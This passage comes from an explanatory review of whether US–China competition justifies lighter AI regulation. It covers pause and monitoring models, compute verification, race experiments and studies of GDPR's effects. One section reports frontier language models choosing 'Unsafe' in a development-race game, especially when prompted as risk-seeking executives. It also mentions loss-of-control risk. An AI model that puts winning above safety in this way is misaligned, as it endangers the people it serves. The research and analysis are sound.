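Gan's "compute floor" instead fixes the shares of compute for research and safety from the first day and leaves the rest for customers. This spreads the delay over the whole takeoff period, so the leader has more safety knowledge when it reaches the dangerous part. With 5 percent for research and 25 percent for safety, the risk is about half what it is in a race.

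Much of that improvement comes from the extra safety research. Raising the safety share to 25 percent by taking resources from customers, with no cut in capability research, is alone enough to lower the risk from 80 to 57 percent. The leader keeps its full lead, so the race argument is not a reason to oppose this change, although the companies would lose revenue.

The cap's harmful effect also depends on the assumption, in Gan's main version, that the first country to complete takeoff ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening to stop the other. A faster leader therefore shortens the time during which the follower can cause a disaster. If the follower remains dangerous, the cap is about as bad as racing, and the older-model rule is slightly better. Citing the 97 percent figure against regulation therefore means assuming that winning would make the world safe, which is close to the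 third premise of the race argument.

Under the same favourable assumption, a one-sided pause does better than every other policy in the table. The leader spends its entire lead on safety research, restarts just as the follower draws level, and pulls away again because its research is faster. The policy is risky because a leader that was wrong about the 12 months would fall behind.

The leader could pause for longer by protecting its discoveries. Halving the rate at which they spread to the follower lengthens catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. If the leader uses all of the extra time, the risk falls to 18 percent. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for controls on chip exports, lengthens catch-up time to only 13.3 months. Gan doesn't estimate what either policy would cost, so it isn't clear from these figures which is better value.

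All these figures are based on the assumption that the follower races regardless of what the leader does. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that an American race for it might provoke China into one. They want the United States to pursue safety both alone and with others, because a race could lead to a rival overtaking it, war, or humanity losing control of AI. In the model behind *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging country also avoids using a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging country is not very capable. If the follower behaved this way, one-sided restraint would be safer than Gan's figures suggest.

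### An agreement with a clock

If both countries pause capability research and continue safety research, the gap between them stays the same. Gan finds that a 12-month joint pause lowers the risk to 27 percent, barely better than a pause by the leader alone. But a joint pause can last longer because the leader does not lose its lead. The risk falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36 months, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger from both. Without that assumption, the 24-month pause still leaves a risk of 79 percent.

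Each country would nevertheless like to cheat. Gan illustrates this by valuing a country's survival at 1 and control over the future at 4, with control split equally unless one side breaks away. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Development costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country then receives:

- 2.5 if both pause (0.9 × 3 − 0.2)
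- 1.0 if both race (0.6 × 3 − 0.8)
- 3.2 if it advances alone and the other side does not respond (0.8 × 5 − 0.8)
- 0.6 if it waits while the other advances (0.8 × 1 − 0.2)

Each country does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer a joint pause to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and monitoring can resolve it. If one country breaks the pause and the other discovers this in time, the other restarts its own programme, and the cheater's payoff is 1.0 instead of 3.2. Complying gives 2.5, so a 32 percent chance of discovery is enough to make cheating no better on average than complying.

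"In time" means before a cheating follower would overtake the halted leader. A follower that started cheating at the beginning of the pause would need 12 months to do this. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that started later would move faster, and monitoring must become more intensive to have the same chance of discovering it in time. The cost in the next table is in the same units as the payoffs.

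| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring to each country | Cost at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 0.50 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.90 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when a follower that cheats needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, both countries could still deter cheating, but neither would consider the monitoring worth its cost.

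At half the price, cooperation lasts through month 31.8. That is the cutoff because a cheater would no longer have time to catch up before Gan's pause ends as scheduled at month 36, not because monitoring becomes too expensive. At double the price, the countries never reach an agreement. If the leader needs two months to restart after discovering a violation, the original 18.9 months of cooperation shrink to 10.9. A verified promise to do equal amounts of safety research extends the original 18.9 months to 25.5, because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides.

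These dates depend on the values assigned to survival and control, and Gan says no evidence guides that choice. The catastrophe risks in the game are also lower than those in his takeoff scenario. When he uses the scenario's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation by restarting development. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from violating the agreement. Under these risks, an agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4, after safety research has made the leader's threat to restart believable. If the risk of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, the gain from cooperating is so small that the agreement fails almost immediately at the original price.

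A 32 percent chance of detection may also be too low for a real government. It makes cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would go undetected about two times in three. Under Gan's formula, a 50 percent chance of detection would lower each country's payoff by 1.56 at the very start, which is already more than it gains from the agreement.

Agreements are hardest to maintain between close rivals. If the follower has as much compute as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two are equal, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, and an agreement can work only if a small lead isn't decisive. A leading country that wants a treaty therefore has a reason to keep its lead, which gives it time to respond to a violation. But a lead can also make an agreement harder to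 reach. If the leader expects to win 60 percent of control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the last date when an agreement can work falls to month 2.9.

### Whether either country could check

Gan's example assumes a fixed cost of monitoring, but *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why the real cost may rise. Barnett proposes a regime that would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have to establish that the declared data centres were obeying the limit and that no large undeclared ones existed. The second task is harder, particularly when a rival has military sites that it won't open.

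A few factories make nearly all the most advanced AI chips, so tracking new ones is feasible today. Finding chips that smugglers have already moved is much harder. Better algorithms also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by a factor of 3 to 60 each year according to the estimates that Barnett cites. Even at the low end, a compute limit would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to keep blocking the same capability. Barnett would therefore restrict some AI research too, although research is harder to monitor than chips.

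He also argues for acting before anyone has built a catastrophically dangerous model. Training one might take 10,000 chips or more, but running it might take only a few, and no country could prove to another that it had deleted every copy. This would be a serious problem for a pause that began late in the takeoff period.

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals did. If they can't monitor one another well, each may continue in the hope that the others will give up first, even if they all want to stop. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact that relies more on rewards. The lagging country agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes both countries have enough to lose that the pact enforces itself.

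### What rivals know about each other

Inspections reveal how far each country has got, and that knowledge can be dangerous in itself. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, build on the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which the team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. Here, luck also matters. If two countries' performance levels are k₁ and k₂, the first wins with probability

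e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small advantage is. Suppose two equal countries are racing and one gains 0.1 in performance by cutting safety. When m is 1, that country's chance of winning rises from 50 to about 52 percent, which hardly justifies risking a disaster. When m is 30, the same advantage raises its chance to 95 percent.

When countries learn that the gap between them is wide, they compete less, because the country behind has little chance and the leader can be careful without losing its lead. If they learn that they are close, they cut safety to get ahead. In the main illustration, where the countries are bitter rivals, public knowledge of both sides' capabilities is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. Armstrong and colleagues' warning about openness therefore applies mainly to decisive races.

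The American and Soviet missile race shows how secrecy can do harm. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that America was far behind. The United States built up rapidly in response to a Soviet lead that didn't exist. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. With Sputnik, openness sped up the race, because the public launch of a Soviet satellite showed Washington that the race was close. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, and the missile build-up was mainly about numbers of weapons rather than unsafe technology.

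AI may now be closer to the decisive case, because Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology improves on an existing one, as each frontier model does. If so, publishing precise measurements of a narrow lead could encourage both countries to cut safety. Gan's agreement still needs transparency, however. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that information can help countries, as it can help companies, when they can respond to each other. Their one-move model does not allow such responses.

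### When foreign competition favours stricter rules

In *Balancing the tradeoff between regulation and innovation for artificial intelligence* (2024), Chan, Papyshev and Yarime reach a conclusion that seems to contradict the race argument directly. They study AI products that exploit consumers in legal but unethical ways, such as steering shoppers towards the seller's own goods. In their model, stricter regulation means a higher chance that consumers find out about the exploitation.

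The best level of strictness first falls and then rises as foreign competition grows. When competition is weak, domestic firms can easily win customers by improving their products, so they keep innovating under strict rules. When competition is strong, consumers can rely on good foreign products, and protecting consumers matters more than encouraging domestic firms. A strict rule discourages enough useful innovation to justify a lighter one only when competition is moderate. Minimal regulation is not best for consumers at any level of competition.

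This result differs from Gan's mainly because Chan and colleagues treat foreign AI as a useful product, while Gan treats it as a threat. Chan and colleagues count a consumer's switch to a better foreign system as a benefit, but a government that feared dependence on China would count it as a loss. The rules also differ. Gan's cap applies to training itself, whereas making a company reveal its sales practices needn't slow the training of its next model. Both results could therefore hold in the same country, which could protect consumers strictly and still be cautious about limiting development on its own. Neither result supports a general claim that foreign competition makes regulation do more harm than good.

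### Showing restraint without slowing down

A leader that refuses to slow down might still try to reassure its rival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. The aim is to keep a frightened rival from attacking before America gains an overwhelming advantage. This kind of restraint leaves American labs free to race, so it does not directly address accidents or loss of control.

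Promises are a weak form of reassurance because their value falls as American power grows. The United States risks sanctions and a damaged reputation if it breaks a promise today, but it might no longer care about either once it has an overwhelming advantage. Its leaders may also change, or want different things once domination becomes possible. Spending money to prove good intentions doesn't solve this, because an aggressive government gains even more from avoiding an attack until it is ready, and so would also pay.

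A better signal would ensure that the United States lost something if it later broke its promise. It could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely, having agreed that the host would seize or destroy them if America attacked. But America might gain much more from an attack than it lost in chips, and it might take the chips back by force. America could also build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, but developers can't yet make such refusals reliable. A rival would also have to trust that America had no secret system without this restriction, and that the restricted systems would not help build a successor without it.

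Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure what will happen. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI can give a country overwhelming power, a 50 percent chance that America would get that power first, and a 50 percent chance that America would then use it against China. The combined risk is 12.5 percent. Measures that halved the last chance would cut the combined risk to about 6 percent, which might be low enough that attacking would seem more dangerous to Beijing than waiting. The measures could be temporary if China expected to catch up.

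## Experiments in which people and AI models play a development race

Formal models of an AI race assume that competitors calculate what they would gain by cutting safety and then act on the result, but people may not behave this way. Researchers can test the assumption by paying volunteers to play a simplified race, although the volunteers' choices are weak evidence of how the American and Chinese governments would act.

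### A race for a two-pound prize

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and asked each to run a company in a technological race. The main analysis covers 338 participants. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a company forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5.

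Choosing Unsafe also earns more points immediately. Two players who choose Safe earn 1 point each, and two who choose Unsafe earn 2 each. If they choose differently, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. These amounts are small compared with the prize of 100 points, worth £2, for whoever is further ahead at the end. Players who tie get 50 points each. The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it has a 20 percent chance of ending, so it lasts nine rounds on average.

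The cost of choosing Unsafe comes at the end, when a player who has won or tied may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback is

maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / total rounds)

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback, however recklessly they had played.

For example, in a race that ends after five rounds, with a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose Safe each collect 5 points along the way and half the prize, for a total of 55 points. If player A instead chooses Unsafe in the first round only, A finishes half a step ahead, with 6.4 points from the rounds and the full 100-point prize. A's chance of a setback is 60 percent × 1/5, or 12 percent, so A can expect 0.88 × 106.4, or about 94 points, while B gets 4.6.

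B can respond by choosing Unsafe in the second round. If both then return to Safe, they tie, and each can expect about 49 points. That is less than the 55 each would have had if A had not chosen Unsafe first, but far more than B would get by staying behind. A now has the same reason to pull ahead again in the third round. If both choose Unsafe in all five rounds, each can expect only 24 points.

### Two predictions that failed

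Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and people's general attitude to risk to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time at both levels of risk. In a separate task that measured attitude to risk, each person picked one of six gambles, and their choice did not predict their behaviour in the race.

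The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing these early results. People in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more than in the other two groups in an unadjusted comparison. But by the published counts, 69 percent of the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group and 43 percent of the 90 percent group. In a regression that adjusts for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, and allows for partners influencing each other, the difference is no longer statistically significant. A low risk may well have encouraged Unsafe play, but these results are weak evidence that it did.

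People also responded to risk much less sharply than theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han modeled their own game and found that if players reliably adopt whichever strategy has the highest payoff, nearly everyone chooses Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60 percent and nearly everyone chooses Safe when it is 90 percent. The model came close to the real data only after they added a good deal of random choice.

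### Copying a rival and falling behind

After both predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns, so these findings are exploratory. The clearest pattern was that people chose Unsafe more often when their opponent had just done so. They also tended to choose Unsafe more often when they were behind, at least in some situations.

The table shows the regression coefficients as probabilities for a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real pattern.

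| What has happened | Coefficient | New chance of choosing Unsafe | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival chose Unsafe last round (simpler regression) | 0.863 | 70% | below 0.001 |
| The rival chose Unsafe last round and the player chose Safe (fuller regression) | 0.607 | 65% | 0.002 |
| The player is one step behind after both chose Safe | 0.296 | 57% | 0.048 |
| The player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 55% | below 0.1 |

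The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is the less robust of the two main findings. It is no longer significant if the regression leaves out the player's first-round choice (p = 0.113). It also depends on the player's previous move. After an Unsafe move, the estimated effect reverses, with players who were ahead slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The simpler regression, which averages over these situations, shows no sign that being behind made people less safe.

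The copying effect is stronger, though its size is uncertain. The preregistered type of statistical model, which allows each pair its own general tendency towards Unsafe play, gives a coefficient of only 0.282 (p = 0.057), enough to raise a 50 percent chance to 57 percent. Part of the larger estimate may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that none of these figures isolates cause and effect, because each move depends on everything both players have done so far.

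Copying could in principle support restraint, since a player who sees a Safe move is more likely to answer with one. Fudenberg and Koh rely on this mechanism when they argue that companies could keep to a safe pace by watching each other. In the experiment, though, restraint often did not last. The registered model implies that in a typical pair, a player who was level with the rival still chose Unsafe about 60 percent of the time after a round in which both had chosen Safe.

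Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure as well as address individual risk. This may be right, but they didn't test it, because every group had a rival and the same prize, and only the maximum risk differed between groups. A test would need a group with a smaller prize, or one in which people developed the technology alone.

### Language models in the same race

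In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same two-player game, each against a copy of itself. The subtitle calls them frontier models, but five are small, cheap versions: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The other two are Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

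In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22 percent, Claude Opus 5 33 percent and GPT-5.4-nano 54 percent. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 percent. People, at 56 percent, were in the middle. The models also responded differently to the level of risk:

| Share of Unsafe choices | 10% maximum risk | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (after the first round) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
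| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5's choices changed the most with the level of risk. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. Its overall rate of 33 percent suggests that it also chose Safe almost every time at the middle level. This is the best joint policy. In a race of average length, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect 61 points each at a maximum risk of 10 percent, compared with 59 for two who always choose Safe. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, two players who always choose Unsafe can expect only 27 each. Two copies of one model may reach the joint optimum more easily than two strangers, because they are likely to make the same choice. Rivals who use different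 models would not have this advantage.

People differed from one another much more than each model varied between races. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play, and all eleven appeared among the human players. Every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them, and 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's fell into three. Similar averages can also come from different ways of playing. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its opponent's last move carried only 7 percent of the weight in a statistical model that predicted its choices, compared with 48 percent for people. For Claude Sonnet 5, which played far more safely than people, the figure was 51 percent.

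Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, when the prompt described a company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious. A model's restraint in this game is therefore little evidence of what it would advise a government or company that had told it to win.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different and weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly 17 percent of the time. The Claude models may have understood the race much better, but the study does not show whether they did.

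Two of the models also played in groups of three, four and five. GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16 percent of the time in groups of three, 27 percent in groups of four and 22 percent in groups of five, while GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Adding rivals therefore did not steadily increase recklessness, whereas it usually does in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. But the payoffs also changed with group size, so this isn't a clean test of that prediction.

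### From companies in a game to governments

The most important difference between this game and a contest between states is who suffers when something goes wrong. In the game, a setback ruins only a player who took the risk and won or tied. The loser keeps the points from each round. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, this makes it sensible to lose on purpose. Against a rival who chooses Unsafe in all five rounds, a player who matches every move can expect 6 points, while one who starts with Safe and stays half a step behind is sure of 8.6. If a powerful AI escaped human control, coming second would not protect a state. The formal models give different results on whether a shared danger makes competitors more careful, and an experiment in which players bear only their own risk can't settle the question.

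Players also decided alone, for tiny stakes, with two minutes for each move, unlike most governments setting security policy. Neither study named the United States or China, so neither tests whether people race harder against a foreign rival. Survey experiments that vary how the rivalry is described come closer to testing this. No player could act as a regulator or impose a common rule on both companies. The results therefore help explain why competitors might find it hard to stop a race themselves, but they can't show how much a rule would slow it or whether the players would obey.

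Role-play exercises include governments as players, but they are much less controlled. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes Intelligence Rising, a game in which two teams play states and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team commits to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens. Over 43 games between 2020 and 2024, facilitators saw races destabilise the simulated world and saw international agreements emerge and then come under strain. They came to regard cooperation as crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

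These findings come from the reflections of three senior facilitators of the game, which is partly meant to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. The facilitator also strongly influences the outcome. At a session in Paris described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The ban shows what a group of former officials, academics and AI researchers would consider doing, but the higher risk of war was the moderator's judgement, so the session isn't independent evidence that such a ban would be dangerous.

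RAND, an American research institute, runs exercises that focus on a single government. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which participants advise the US president. The participants learn that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then an American company says it has already built such a system and asks for government support.

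Participants often favoured more investment and looser energy rules to help American developers, but they disagreed about how far to go. Those who thought the first country to succeed would gain a decisive advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China. The exercise can't show who was right, but it shows that the advice depended heavily on whether participants believed that a lead would last and that winning would bring security, which are the first and third premises of the race argument.

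Running more exercises has limited benefit. Rich Girven writes that the RAND team has completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, an average of about six per scenario. War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and security, argues that wargames usually have too few runs and too many uncontrolled variables to support statistical conclusions. The RAND scenario also scripts the Chinese programme. Participants can debate whether Beijing would accept an offer to slow down, but nobody responds on Beijing's behalf.

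## What earlier regulation did to innovation

The second premise of the race argument is about how much a rule slows a real company, which models and games can't show. Few AI laws are old enough to study, so most of the evidence comes from rules on personal data, employment, finance, pollution and medicines.

### Separating a rule from everything else

Economists use a method called difference-in-differences to estimate a law's effect from a natural experiment. Suppose investors fund 100 start-ups a month in each of two similar countries. One country passes a data protection law, and its monthly total falls to 95, while the other's rises to 110 over the same period. If the first country's total would also have reached 110 without the law, then the law reduced the total by 15 a month, rather than 5.

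The estimate is right only if the number of deals would have changed equally in both countries without the law. If the regulated country also raised interest rates that year and lost 8 deals because of it, the law accounts for only 7. Investors may also move their money to the other country to avoid the law. If 5 of that country's 110 deals came about this way, both countries would have had 105 without the law, and the regulated country lost 10 because of it. The law still widened the gap between the two countries by 15 deals, and a government worried about a rival may care more about the gap.

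### American investors and European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018. It limits how companies collect and use personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of annual revenue, whichever is larger. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared venture capital deals in Europe and the United States from 2014 to 2019. Relative to deals in American start-ups, the number of European deals led by American investors fell by about 21 percent, and the money invested in them fell by 13 percent.

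The number of deals by European investors fell by 13 percent and their value by 4.5 percent. Neither fall is statistically significant, but 13 percent isn't small, so European investors may still have reacted.

Start-ups that relied on data and those raising money for the first time lost the most. American investors also became more likely to join deals led by Europeans, which suggests that much of the problem was judging a start-up's compliance from a distance. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary of the paper, estimates the lost American investment at about $1.6 billion a year and reports that the effect weakened over time.

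The comparison has the weakness described above, because a large cut in American corporate tax also took effect in 2018. If that cut made American start-ups more attractive, the method would count its effect as part of the GDPR's. A revised version by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) deals with this by adding a third comparison, between industries that depend heavily on data and industries that don't. A general American boom should lift both kinds of industry, whereas the GDPR should mainly hurt those that depend on data. They find a 19 percent relative fall in European deals that involved American investors but no European investors. This is good evidence that the law changed how Americans invested, but it doesn't mean that European start-ups lost 19 percent of their funding, since some of the money may have come back through joint deals.

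Jian Jia and Liad Wagman, who worked on the first version, had support from the Data Catalyst Institute, a technology policy group.

### The apps that disappeared

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) reports much larger effects. It covers 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and the number of new apps fell by 47 percent after GDPR took effect.

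The apps that left had only about 3 percent of the market. The new apps that were never released matter more, because some would have become popular. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40 percent. Janßen and colleagues estimate that in the long run consumers would lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps. Their main estimate assumes that nobody can predict which apps will succeed. Developers seem able to predict a little, however, since the number of successful new apps fell by less than the number of new apps overall.

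Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proper control group. In the year after the law took effect, 42 percent of apps by European developers disappeared, but so did 38 to 50 percent of apps by developers in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. A simple difference-in-differences calculation would therefore show little or no effect on exits. Janßen and colleagues argue that the law affected apps everywhere because it covers any developer with European users.

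Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, offer another explanation, that Google was clearing apps out of its store. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that broke its privacy rules. The store lost 116,654 apps on one day in late March 2018, about two months before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps in Apple's store barely changed that spring and fell by about a tenth over the following quarters.

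Kollnig and Binns are probably right that Google's privacy purge caused many of the exits. Apps that asked for sensitive personal information were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter. Janßen and colleagues take this as a sign that the GDPR was responsible, but the purge would have produced the same pattern. The purge explains the fall in new apps less well, because new apps also fell by about half in Apple's store. But that decline began in 2017, when developers may have been preparing for the law or the market may have been filling up. The law very likely discouraged some apps, but the study by Janßen and colleagues can't show that it removed a third of them.

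### French firms with 49 employees

A French company that reaches 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) used this threshold to study how the prospect of regulation affects firms still below it. A successful invention tends to make a company grow, so a firm with 49 employees has a reason not to invent.

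The share of firms that innovate drops just below the threshold of 50 employees. Those firms might differ in some other way, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what firms did when demand for their exports rose for reasons outside their control. Firms usually innovate more when demand rises, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

Aghion and colleagues then used a model of the whole economy to estimate the rules' total effect. In the model, the rules act like a 2.6 percent tax on profit and lower innovation by 5.7 percent, which reduces annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. Most of the loss comes from firms already above the threshold, which gain less from growing.

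Only the number of minor inventions fell. A firm that expects a major invention to take it far past 50 employees has little reason to hold back because of the threshold. This is somewhat reassuring for frontier AI, where companies are pursuing very large rewards and are already far bigger than any small-firm threshold. But a law that applied only above a set amount of computing power could tempt a smaller developer to stay just below that amount.

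### Rules that cost little or helped

In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting selected companies test new financial products under its supervision. Regulators also call this a sandbox, although it works differently from the one Acemoglu and Lensman propose. Because companies joined at different times, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) could separate the effect of joining from general changes in the market. Companies raised 15 percent more capital after they joined, and their chance of raising any rose by 50 percent. They were also more likely to survive and to get patents.

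Abiri cites these results as evidence that rules can help innovation, and also reports that companies which completed testing received 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. That figure is a poor guide to the scheme's effect because the regulator chose who could take part, and companies that finished successfully were probably better than average to begin with. Even the 15 percent gain is relative to companies that went through the ordinary approval process without help. It shows that guidance can reduce the burden of financial licensing, but does not show that licensing imposes no burden.

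Drug approval is a similar case. From 1992, American drug companies paid fees that funded more reviewers, and the Food and Drug Administration accepted deadlines in return. According to figures that Abiri cites, the median review time fell from 26.6 months before the change to 9.9 months from 2012 to 2022, while the number of approvals rose. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and more than half of new drugs now qualify for some kind of expedited process, so the deadlines don't explain the whole drop. Abiri concludes that well-designed procedures can shorten development as a whole, but the figures cover only the final review, which comes after years of clinical trials. They do show that a regulator can work much faster while still requiring approval before sale.

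The strongest claim that regulation helps innovation is the Porter hypothesis, named after the economist Michael Porter. It holds that a well-designed environmental rule can push companies to find better ways of working, which may save them more than they spend on complying. Companies might overlook these savings until a rule makes them search. The weak version of the hypothesis predicts only more innovation, while the strong version also predicts higher productivity.

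The Porter hypothesis holds that well-designed environmental regulation can spur innovation and make firms more competitive. The OECD describes the evidence on it as inconclusive, with results that vary between studies of firms, industries and whole countries. Abiri writes that a meta-analysis of 58 studies "confirms" that environmental regulations consistently drive innovation, and credits it to Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb. But their paper, *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018), covered 103 publications and examined competitiveness, on which they say there is little consensus. The number 58 matches a different paper, *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), which found that environmental regulation generally increases green innovation.

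More green innovation is also close to what an environmental rule is meant to produce. The AI equivalent would be better methods of testing and controlling models. Those methods would be valuable, especially if Gan is right that safety research lowers the danger of a race, but they wouldn't show that an AI rule leaves the development of more capable models unaffected.

### Early results on AI

In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers elsewhere in Europe. Their first analysis, of about 8,000 people, found that Italians' output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered, while more people in Italy used tools that get around internet blocks. Their later analysis, of more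 than 36,000 programmers, found that experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, but inexperienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT took a finished product away from its users. It was too brief to show whether such orders discourage companies from developing AI, and nobody in Italy was training a rival to ChatGPT's model at the time, so it provides little evidence of how much regulation slows the development of frontier AI.

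In data on more than 55,000 companies founded between 2005 and 2023, the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the number in the United States after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. None of the Act's duties applied yet, so any effect must have come from what founders and investors expected. But ChatGPT's release in November 2022 set off an investment boom centred on American companies, which could have widened the gap even without the proposal. Databases also tend to record young companies late, and if they record European ones later than American ones, the data for the last few years will exaggerate the fall.

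Two other figures are often cited. Brookings' *The global AI race*, a commentary from late 2024, says that complying with the AI Act will cost an estimated €400,000 per company and reduce European AI investment by 20 percent over the next five years. Both figures appear to come from a 2021 report by the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank that criticised the draft law. In that report, €400,000 was the most that a small or medium-sized company would pay if it deployed a high-risk system. Most AI systems are not classed as high-risk, so the figure is far too high as an average for all companies.

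The 20 percent figure was a forecast for the five years starting in 2021. The Center took an estimate of extra costs from a study for the European Commission and applied it to all AI spending. The study's researchers objected that their estimate covered only high-risk systems, and only companies that weren't already doing any of the required work. Neither number is accurate as people repeat it, though the true cost could still be substantial.

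### Why Europe fell behind

Europe has fewer large technology companies than the United States, and supporters of the race argument often blame its rules. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, disagrees in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024). As Abiri summarises the article, Bradford accepts that digital rules impose costs, especially on small firms, but thinks other causes matter far more. Europe's capital markets are small and divided by national borders, so a growing company struggles to raise large sums. Harsh bankruptcy laws make failure more costly for founders, and restrictive immigration policy makes it harder to recruit talented foreigners. Labour law makes it expensive to hire for a project that may fail.

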